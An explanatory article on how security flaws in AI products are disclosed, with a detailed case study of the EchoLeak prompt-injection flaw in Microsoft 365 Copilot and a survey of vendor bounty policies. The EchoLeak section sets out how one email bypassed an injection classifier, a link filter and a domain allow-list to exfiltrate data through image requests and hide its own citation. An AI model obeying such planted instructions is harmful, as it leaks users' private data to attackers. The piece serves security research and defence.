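# How security flaws in AI products are reported, fixed and made public

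## Private reports, public deadlines and prompt injection

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a product's maker, and eventually the public, that the product has a security flaw. The usual form today is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. The practice developed for ordinary software, and the companies that sell chatbots, email assistants and coding agents have largely adopted it, though it suits some of their flaws better than others. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took about five months in 2025 to go from report to full fix. It exposed Copilot to a type of attack that security researchers call prompt injection. These attacks exploit the way language models read text, so fixing one product leaves the underlying weakness in place.

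### The path of an ordinary report

Suppose a researcher finds that a document viewer runs hidden code whenever it opens a specially made file. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes five roles in handling such a flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter tells the vendor about it; these are often the same person. The vendor makes or maintains the product. The deployer has to install the repair, and might be a hospital's IT department or someone with a laptop. Some cases also have a coordinator, who passes information between the others, which helps when a vendor does not answer or when the same flaw affects many companies' products.

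The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies advise vendors on each step of disclosure in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). A vendor should publish a policy that explains where to send reports and which tests outsiders may run, and includes a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The researcher then sends a summary of the flaw, ideally with a proof of concept (a small demonstration that it is real) and an assessment of the harm the flaw could do. CISA suggests that the vendor respond within two or three business days, through a channel separate from customer support, where staff might undervalue the report or leak it by accident.

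The vendor's security staff then triage the report, working out whether the flaw is real, how bad it is and how soon to deal with it. Many reports go no further. CERT/CC warns that some are too vague to reproduce and that others describe problems the vendor already knows about. Even when a report is valid, developers have to weigh it against their other work.

If developers confirm the reported flaw, they write a fix and test it. CISA advises them to share the fix with the researcher, who can check whether the attack still works, and to look for other flaws of the same class. The fix can be new code or a mitigation, such as a changed setting that blocks the attack.

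The flaw also needs a name that everybody can use. This is its CVE identifier, a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known software flaws that dates from 1999. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that MITRE, the US non-profit that manages the catalogue, does not issue every number itself. Other organisations, called numbering authorities, issue numbers within their own areas, and MITRE handles disputes. A flaw in an Apache Software Foundation project goes to the foundation first and reaches MITRE only on appeal. CISA encourages vendors to become numbering authorities for their own products, since they know those products best. As a result, the company with the flaw is often the first to decide whether the flaw gets a number.

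An advisory is the vendor's public notice of the flaw, naming the affected versions and the remedy. CISA also wants it to include the root cause, a severity score, any known exploitation, the CVE identifier and, with permission, the researcher's name. It wants the page to be readable without a login or payment. The vendor and researcher agree on a date for publishing the advisory and the CVE record. The researcher often posts a fuller technical account, and deployers install the fix.

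Vendors want time to write a fix that does not break something else, and they prefer no publicity until it is ready. Researchers want the flaw fixed, and many want credit for finding it. Some want money, which they may get from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope. Most also want to publish, partly so that others can learn from the work. Deployers want to hear early enough to protect themselves, preferably with a fix available. These aims conflict over timing, and much of the history of disclosure is an argument about who sets the publication date.

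### From secrecy to deadlines

At first, software vendors decided when to fix the flaws reported to them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), recalls that researchers used to send details to software companies, which ignored them and sometimes threatened legal action. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, companies called it theoretical. Schneier argues that a flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a publicity problem and spends money on it only when the publicity turns bad. The essay argues for one side, but Google's researchers later described similar delays from their own experience.

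Full disclosure, which means publishing all details of a flaw whether or not a fix exists, was a reaction to this. Its best-known venue was Bugtraq, an open mailing list on security flaws that began in 1993. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999), Rauch, a founder of the company that ran the list, gave two reasons to distrust private reporting. First, attackers sometimes have an exploit (a working attack) for months or years before anyone tells the vendor. Second, exploits had repeatedly surfaced between the report and the patch. Leaks could explain some of those cases, but Rauch thought that whatever one person finds, another has probably found or will find. Security researchers call this rediscovery, and it comes up in nearly every later argument about when to disclose flaws.

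Critics replied that Bugtraq equipped attackers and that overworked administrators could not keep up with it. Rauch granted that published exploits could do major damage, but asked how much the same flaws would have done if they had stayed secret, which nobody could measure. The movement was also less absolute than its name suggests, since many people who posted to the list told the vendor first and gave it a chance to respond.

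That habit became a norm called "responsible disclosure". In Schneier's account, software companies and some researchers devised it on the theory that a threat to publish works almost as well as publication. He thought it was a good idea, but only while the threat stayed real. The name caused trouble because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In July 2010, members of Google's security team complained in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) that vendors were using the principle to delay fixes, sometimes for years. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely deployed software. The same month, Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", hoping to move past what *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) called an endless debate.

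A fixed deadline takes the choice of publication date away from the vendor. It sets the disclosure window, which is the time between the private report and the date on which the researcher will publish. CERT/CC used to publish no unfixed flaws at all (Luening, 2000, *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*). It then announced that from 9 October 2000 it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). It would describe the flaw but withhold exploit code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives 45 days.

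Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own, made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when flaws were made public. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. (Project Zero uses "coordinated disclosure" only for that older arrangement; CISA uses the term more broadly and allows for fixed periods.) The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, in which case a slow fix leaves users exposed even if the researcher keeps the flaw secret.

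Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the whole company, describing it as a middle course between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days of ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. It also added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch already scheduled. By February 2015, vendors had fixed 154 flaws reported by Project Zero, 85% of them within the deadline. For the 73 of these reported since October 2014, the share was 95%. This second figure is slightly inflated, because a flaw reported after October and fixed by February had to be fixed fairly quickly. The longer record is similar. By July 2025, 95 of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had recorded under the deadline had become public without a patch.

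It is harder to say how much this speed helped users overall. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline, so some of the faster fixes may have delayed others. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero will shorten its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

### Prompt injection

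So far, we have assumed that a flaw is in a specific piece of code that a developer can find and correct. Prompt injection differs from such flaws because it is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's.

An indirect prompt injection gives an AI system instructions through material it reads, instead of through what the user types. For example, a colleague emails that Friday's lunch is at noon in the canteen, and adds a line at the bottom asking any AI that summarises the message to finish with a fact about penguins. When the user asks an AI assistant for a summary, it reports that lunch is at noon on Friday and that emperor penguins can dive below 500 metres. Neither the user nor the assistant's developer asked for the penguin fact, and the assistant was supposed to read the email without obeying it. Web pages, shared documents and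 calendar invitations can also carry these injections.

This happens because the application combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email, in that order, into a single text. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes a likely continuation from all of it. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer's and user's words more weight than an email's. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email. But the model learned that preference from examples, and no separate mechanism stops it from acting on the email, so a sender who finds the right wording can sometimes get around it.

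The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command and the database will run it. Web developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. But a language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel, so its developers cannot simply copy that fix.

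A planted line that only produces a fact about penguins is harmless, but an attacker can also use one to ask the assistant to look up a password in the user's mailbox and put it into a web link that leads to the attacker's server. Sending private data to an attacker in this way is called exfiltration. Willison expects the same failure in any system that combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Many useful assistants have all three, because people want them to read private mail and fetch things from the web.

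People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and writes a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The model may break no safety rule, because the request can be as harmless as writing about penguins, and the only problem is that it came from an attacker. The categories can overlap, since an attacker could plant a jailbreak in an email, and a user can type a prompt that overrides the developer's instructions without breaking any safety rule. Still, an injection that leaks a stranger's mail looks much like a traditional security flaw, with an attacker, a victim and a product to repair. A jailbreak often has no victim among the product's users, so it fits awkwardly into a process meant to protect them.

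### Hosted and installed products

Who has to act on a fix depends on where the product runs. The document viewer runs on its users' own machines, so when the vendor releases a repair, each user stays exposed until they install it. The time between release and installation is called the patch gap. Attackers use it to study the patch and learn what it closed, and Project Zero has found that they quickly work out the full details even when the vendor and researcher keep quiet. Deployers therefore need the advisory to learn that they have something urgent to install.

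Copilot and most other consumer AI products run on the vendor's computers. A cloud company can be both vendor and deployer, as CERT/CC points out, so it can fix a flaw on its servers for all users without any action by them. This nearly eliminates the patch gap, but it also leaves outsiders able to check much less. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted AI models cannot readily see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. A researcher who wants to show later that the flaw existed therefore needs to have kept good records. In 2024, when Cattell and colleagues wrote, CVE identifiers for hosted services existed but were rare.

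Developers cannot always fix a flaw in an AI product for every user at once. A company that builds on a hosted model may pin it to one version so that its product behaves predictably. If the flaw is fixed only in a newer version, the company's customers don't get the fix until the company switches. Developers release the files of open-weight models for others to run, and they cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. A coding agent may combine a hosted model with a program on the user's laptop, and the fix may belong in either one.

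*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. AI developers told the researchers that a useful report has to name the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several model families and versions, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box, so the vendor may have to ask the reporter for more information before it can tell which product needs fixing.

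## EchoLeak: five months from report to fix

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but the emails it searches can come from anyone.

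Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. In January 2025 it found that one email from a stranger could make Copilot send private data out of a company, and reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Much of what is public about the next five months comes from Goldman's (2025) interview with Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

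### How the email got data out

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim's research group, describes an attack that got past four of Microsoft's defences. No defence covered the first step, which was to get Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. Copilot searched strangers' messages along with the company's own documents and retrieved whatever resembled the user's question. An email about one subject would come up only when the user asked about that subject, so Aim wrote a long email covering many common workplace matters, such as onboarding and leave. In Aim's tests, Copilot retrieved this email in answer to questions on various topics.

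Aim called the attack "zero-click", which is slightly misleading. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but the attack starts only when the victim asks Copilot about something the email mentions, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains. This is little comfort to users, since Copilot is meant to answer such questions. Goldman's article gives the impression that Copilot acts on the email while scanning the mailbox in the background, but in Aim's own demonstration video the victim sends Copilot a message first.

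The first defence to fail was Microsoft's injection filter, which uses classifiers, models trained to recognise prompt injections, to block malicious text before it reaches the language model. Aim's email got through because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia points out that an injection can use almost any subject, tone or language, and that there are few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

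The email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in the text it had been given and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Opening that address would send the information to the attacker. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by having Copilot delete links to outside websites from its answers before users saw them. But the filter recognised only the usual way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting language the model uses for its answers, and missed links written in a less common notation.

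A link works only if someone clicks it, but browsers load images automatically. Aim therefore had Copilot produce an image with the private data in its address, using the same notation to get past the filter. Copilot's content security policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft domains were, so Aim looked for one that would forward a request. It found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site first. A route through Teams needed no invitation. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* traces this route to the service that fetches outside images for link previews. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's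 server and passed on the data.

The last defence to fail was Copilot's source citations, which might have led the victim to the email. The email instructed its "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) conclude in their academic case study, *EchoLeak*, that the victim would have noticed at most a broken link or image.

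The attack could take anything in the model's context, the text the model was working from at that moment. This included the chat history, any documents Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker would not have got the whole mailbox at once, but did not need to know what was in it, because the model selected the data to be taken.

In a later account of its defences, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The injection filter is probabilistic, so it is unsurprising that it missed something. The link filter and the list of trusted domains were fixed rules, which Microsoft prefers where it can use them. They failed because a fixed rule gives no guarantee in cases its designers did not foresee.

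### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia calls the central step of the attack an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a language model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Someone who emails a company from outside should have no access to its files, but the model can read both the email and the files, and it can use that access on the sender's behalf.

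An email that gets an assistant to add a fact about penguins is a prompt injection but not a scope violation, because it involves no private data. Ravia thinks the narrower category will help people build defences, as happened with buffer overflows, a broad family of memory errors in ordinary software. Once programmers had a name for one type, the stack overflow, they could develop a protection aimed at it. Similarly, a defender might look for outside text that would make the assistant access internal data, which is a more specific warning sign than text that contains instructions.

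Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term, because he has seen similar attacks in a dozen products. In his view, EchoLeak has the same cause as any other prompt injection. The flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), also uses an old category, injection. Aim had a commercial reason to want a new category, because it offers a product that it says protects against scope violations. Still, the term does describe the step at which an attack goes from distorting a summary to stealing data.

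The claim that EchoLeak was the first attack of its kind is also too broad. In 2023, Johann Rehberger reported data theft through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat, which Microsoft fixed. He recounts the history in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In August 2024, Willison's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* described a video in which hidden text in an email made Copilot leak data when the user asked for a summary of that email. Ravia acknowledges such earlier attacks but says that, unlike EchoLeak, they either needed the user to point the assistant at the malicious material or tightly limited what an attacker could take.

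### The dates

Aim and Microsoft have given exact dates only for the end of the process. The catalogue entry also includes the date Microsoft reserved the CVE number. Customers would have learned nothing from the reservation, because a reserved number has no public description.

| Date | Event | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft | Month only | Goldman |
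| 9 April 2025 | Microsoft reserves the CVE number | Exact | GCVE |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a first fix | Month only | Goldman |
| May 2025 | Microsoft discovers further security problems around the flaw | Month only | Goldman |
| May 2025 | Microsoft deploys the full server-side fix | Month only | Reddy and Gujral |
| 31 May 2025 | Date shown on Aim's post | Exact, but probably not the date of release | Ravia |
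| 11 June 2025 | Aim's research, Microsoft's advisory and the CVE record become public | Exact | GCVE, Goldman |

The "five months" in most accounts is roughly the time from the report to publication. If Microsoft finished the fix in May, it took between 90 and 150 days, depending on the exact dates. Reddy and Gujral call Microsoft's patches "emergency" patches, which is hard to reconcile with their own timeline.

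Aim probably published its post on 11 June, the same day as Microsoft's advisory, although the post is dated 31 May. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) described the report as "out today" on 11 June, and Cybersecurity Dive also placed the post on that day. Microsoft's advisory, copied in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has "No" in the field for whether the flaw was already public. Somebody has also edited the post, which is now on the website of Cato Networks, whose AI research group used to be Aim's. SecurityWeek quotes it as calling EchoLeak "a novel practical attack", while Cato's version has "the first practical attack". The 31 May date is most likely that of a draft.

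Fortune had the story in advance and published it on 11 June at 8 a.m. New York time. The CVE record appeared about 80 minutes later, at 9:22, in the catalogue that security teams rely on.

Microsoft, which issues CVE numbers for its own products, gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Both scores are based on the judgment that an attacker needs no account and no action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also judged that the attack could do harm beyond the flawed component and allow limited tampering with data.

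### Why it took so long

Gruss told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" for a flaw like this, because the type of flaw was new and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about the problem and its remedies. Gruss also said that Microsoft had tried and failed to block such attacks at several points, because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface (all the places where an attacker can try something) is so big. Gruss was explaining why the defences failed, but the same difficulties would slow down a repair too. Aim had reported several versions of the attack, so closing one route would not have been enough.

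All of that comes from Aim, which had worked with Microsoft for months but could not see the company's internal work. In its statement to Fortune, Microsoft thanked Aim, said it had updated its products and promised further layers of defence, but did not explain the delay. In its advisory, Microsoft says only that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw and issued the CVE for transparency. Its July 2025 article on prompt injection does not mention EchoLeak, but in it the company says it responds to each report by looking for variants of the same problem. Such a search could have turned up the additional problems in May, though Microsoft has not said that it did.

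The explanation about teams is plausible because the attack involved four components that different engineers probably maintain: an injection filter, the code that cleans up Copilot's answers, a web page's security settings and a Microsoft Teams service. The engineers would also have had to avoid breaking features that customers use, such as link previews.

Novelty probably explains less of the delay. The combination was new, but Microsoft had dealt with data theft through images two years earlier, and researchers had already publicly shown Copilot following instructions in an email. Microsoft was also not much faster after EchoLeak. Rehberger reported another way of getting data out of Copilot on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft marked it as fixed 140 days later, on 5 March 2026. One later case cannot establish the company's usual speed, but it suggests that novelty was not the only reason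 the EchoLeak fix was slow.

Microsoft does not seem to have thought the flaw was minor, either. It gave the flaw a higher severity score than the government database did, and according to Gruss it told Aim that the finding was "super groundbreaking". But the score dates from the end of the process, and the company may have rated the report differently in January.

### What customers could know

Microsoft's customers had no public notice of EchoLeak until 11 June. Earlier demonstrations had made the general danger public, and a cautious administrator might have responded by restricting what Copilot could read. But customers could not have known that somebody had a working attack that got past Microsoft's filters, or that a first attempt to fix the flaw had fallen short. They were also exposed for longer than the five months, because Copilot was already vulnerable when Aim found the flaw.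 Neither Aim's account nor Microsoft's gives the date it became vulnerable.

A warning would have helped only if customers could have acted on it, and Aim has given two different answers about whether they could. Ravia wrote in the post that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. In a separate Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, Aim Security blames Copilot's default configuration and says organisations can set Copilot to ignore outside email, or use data loss prevention tags, which restrict what happens to sensitive material. Gruss also blamed the default configuration in comments to Cybersecurity Dive.

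Both answers could be true if they refer to different times. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches "reportedly introduced options" to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. If so, customers got the setting only with the fix. But if the setting already existed, a short notice in February would have let any company protect itself, though it would have lost Copilot's help with outside mail. A company that handles medical records or merger plans might readily have accepted that loss.

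Aim's page also says that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected". Ravia's post says only that Aim was "not aware of" any affected customers, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive only that there was no evidence that anyone had been a target. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and the company told Fortune that it had dealt with the issue before it affected customers. CISA's entry in the CVE record lists exploitation as "none", without stating CISA's evidence.

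Microsoft was in the best position to check. The stolen data would have passed through its Teams service, so its logs might have contained requests that fitted the attack. But Microsoft has not said publicly which logs it searched, how far back they went, or whether it looked for the other versions of the attack that Aim had reported. Customers would have struggled to check, because the victim's browser would have been contacting a Microsoft domain, which is normal in an office that uses Teams, and Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email. "No customers were affected" is therefore best read as "Microsoft found no sign of an attack". That is still some evidence that no attack happened, since a thief using this method would have left traces on Microsoft's computers, but nobody outside the company can tell how thoroughly it searched. Reddy and Gujral go beyond the evidence when they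 say that coordinated disclosure "prevented harm", because that requires knowing that someone would otherwise have used the attack.

### If Aim had published after 90 days

Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. Goldman reports that it did so in the hope that other vendors with similar weaknesses "will wake up". Gruss thought the same problem might affect Salesforce's Agentforce and tools that connect assistants to other applications through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. Other vendors could not react to research they had not seen, so Aim's hope is a good reason to publish but a strange one for waiting. A stronger reason to wait is that publishing earlier would have exposed Copilot's users to the attack before Microsoft had finished fixing the flaw.

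A 90-day deadline counted from a report in January would have expired between 1 April and 1 May. Microsoft was then preparing its first fix or had just released it, and had not yet found the additional problems. Publishing the full method would have given attackers a technique that required one email and no account. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral. They could not have installed a patch, because the flaw was on Microsoft's servers, but they could have turned Copilot off or, if the setting existed, stopped it from reading outside email.

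This assumes that Microsoft would have kept to the same schedule, but it might have moved faster if Aim had announced the deadline in January. Vendors fixed most of the flaws Project Zero reported within 90 days when they knew publication was coming. Microsoft could also have used a crude stopgap on its servers, such as preventing Copilot from showing any images. That would have annoyed some users and might not have stopped every version of the attack, but a deadline would have given Microsoft more reason to accept those drawbacks in April instead of holding out for a cleaner repair.

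Aim could also have published a warning in April that outside email could make Copilot leak data and that Microsoft's fix was incomplete, without revealing the method. Attackers would have learned that a flaw existed, which would have shortened their search, though Aim's three months of work suggests that finding it took effort. But customers could have decided for themselves whether to keep using Copilot, and the makers of similar products would have heard about the problem six to ten weeks earlier.

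## Which reports AI vendors accept, and on what terms

Microsoft accepted that EchoLeak, which Aim had reported, was a security flaw, and a fix, a CVE number and an advisory eventually followed. Many reports about AI products lead to none of these. The vendor's staff first decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, a safety problem with the model or a product working as intended, and most of what happens next depends on that decision.

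Suppose three people write to a company that makes an AI assistant. One has found that a stranger's email can make the assistant leak the user's mail. Another has a prompt that gets the assistant to explain how to make a weapon. The third has got it to run a Python program.

The mail leak is a vulnerability. In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything. The weapon prompt is a jailbreak. Most vendors treat jailbreaks as a safety problem and ask people to report them through a separate channel. Under its security bounty rules as of July 2024, OpenAI sent people to a feedback form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Anthropic asks for jailbreaks by email. Neither company commits to fixing a particular jailbreak or announcing that it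 existed.

Running the Python program is probably intended behaviour. OpenAI's models run such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they should not be able to do damage, and the company rewards only reports of code that runs outside the sandbox. Similarly, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting that accepts the agent's edits automatically. Other software may then run the edited files, but Anthropic considers the user who turned on the setting responsible for that.

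Google also has a category called "abuse risk" for features that people can misuse to cause unexpected damage. According to its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a vulnerability requires a fix, but a feature with an abuse risk should often stay available, with protections against large-scale misuse.

The classification also affects whether the public learns about a flaw. OpenAI (2025) does not give CVE numbers to jailbreaks or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It generally gives none to server-side flaws either, even when it accepts them as vulnerabilities. If EchoLeak had been a flaw in an OpenAI product, it would probably not have been listed in the CVE catalogue.

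### What 264 vendors' policies cover

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took product lists in nine AI categories from Gartner, a market research firm, and counted each company once. They then looked for a disclosure policy on each company's website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which companies use to post their security contacts.

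Of the vendors studied, 96 (36%) had no discoverable way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models lacked a reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

Only 48 of the 264 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies put each type of flaw in or out of scope:

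| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are easy to misread, because they leave out every policy that does not mention the flaw. The 71% for prompt injection means ten mentions out of 14, so at most ten of the 264 vendors explicitly invited such reports. The figure for hallucination rests on seven mentions. (Piao and colleagues also give it as 17%, apparently because they divided the one inclusion by the six exclusions.)

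Vendors were most likely to put a flaw in scope when they described it by its result. Policies that mentioned a breach of data access, authorisation or another security goal put it in scope 29 times out of 32. An attack like EchoLeak fits both "prompt injection" and "access to other people's data", so a researcher might do better to begin the report with the stolen data and then explain the injection.

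Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors "proactive" because these explain how to report AI flaws, though only nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, give detailed guidance and encouragement. The 115 "silent" vendors accept security reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The other 103 are "restrictive", which is a misleading name for most of them, since 96 are the companies with no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. (Those seven and the 46 proactive vendors make 53 that mention AI, five more than the study's own total.)

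A vendor whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy, but it had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection make its agent run an attacker's code. The study therefore measures what vendors tell researchers in advance, and provides little evidence of how they treat the reports they get. Ten vendors also ran private bounties whose rules Piao and colleagues could not see. The Gartner lists favour established products, and Piao and colleagues suspect that smaller companies lag further behind. The policies also date from 2025 or earlier, and at least one vendor, OpenAI, has changed its terms since.

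### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Google gives the most detailed reasons. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but its staff struggle to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case Google could keep paying for new ones indefinitely.

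The last two reasons also apply to prompt injection, because attackers can reword an injection as easily as a jailbreak. But an indirect injection harms someone other than its author, which probably explains why vendors that exclude jailbreaks often accept injections that do damage. The argument about a user's own session is weak for the most dangerous jailbreaks, since someone who gets help making a weapon may use it on other people.

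OpenAI gave a different reason in its 2024 rules, saying that safety problems are not separate bugs that developers can fix directly. In the Edinburgh study, only two vendors said they excluded AI flaws because they could not patch them. More cited a lack of demonstrable impact (eight vendors), expected behaviour (seven) or problems with reproducing the flaw (five).

Reproducing a flaw is difficult because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Brown and Jaycox describe cases in which even a clear report with a video was not enough to reproduce the flaw. When Google's staff try an attack and it fails, they cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. Even so, in the programme's first year, about one in six of the more than 140 reports on Google's generative AI products led to a mitigation, roughly the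 same rate as for its other products.

### Terms at four large vendors

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for harms that its security bounty does not cover (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts prompt injections in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. Piao and colleagues had listed OpenAI among vendors that took AI reports only through a separate, unpaid channel, but that is no longer true for attacks like these.

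The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff from chasing attacks they cannot reproduce, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If a malicious email works one time in five and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A large company has far more than ten mailboxes, so the attacker can send many more.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme pays up to $7,500, with the top awards for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for mitigating them. OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000, the news site DIGIT reports. The company may move a report between the two programmes, which could greatly change the reward.

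The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public programme covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with "model content and responses", including jailbreaks, and does not mention prompt injection. A researcher who used an injection to steal data through Claude Code would presumably have to show that the software around the model was at fault. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February 2025, excluded all adversarial testing of the company's models.

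Google seems to judge attacks by their results, so a prompt injection that only produces a strange answer earns nothing. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope in the programme Google launched in October 2025. But the technology site NoypiGeeks describes two of Google's own examples of rewardable flaws, and both are prompt injections. One unlocks the victim's front door through a Google Home device, and the other sends a summary of the victim's email to an attacker.

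Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections only if they have no security impact on anyone besides the attacker. It advertises awards of up to $30,000 for flaws such as code injection, but the most it listed for information disclosure, as of May 2026, was $12,000.

That programme is for the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft ran a separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak affected, for one month in early 2026. Only participants in a hacking event could earn its rewards. Anyone who found a similar flaw today might have to rely on the standard award in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, which is $5,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw and $500 for an incomplete one. Microsoft (2026) introduced these two grades across its bounty programmes in October, so the Copilot amounts from May may be out of date.

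Vendors may also treat a flaw as out of scope because they are already working on the general problem. Microsoft may pay nothing for a type of flaw if it is investigating broad mitigations for it. Anthropic is preparing a broad fix for attacks that make Claude Code run commands without the user's permission, and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. These policies save the companies from paying repeatedly for variants of one problem, but they also give researchers less reason to look for those variants while users are still exposed to them.

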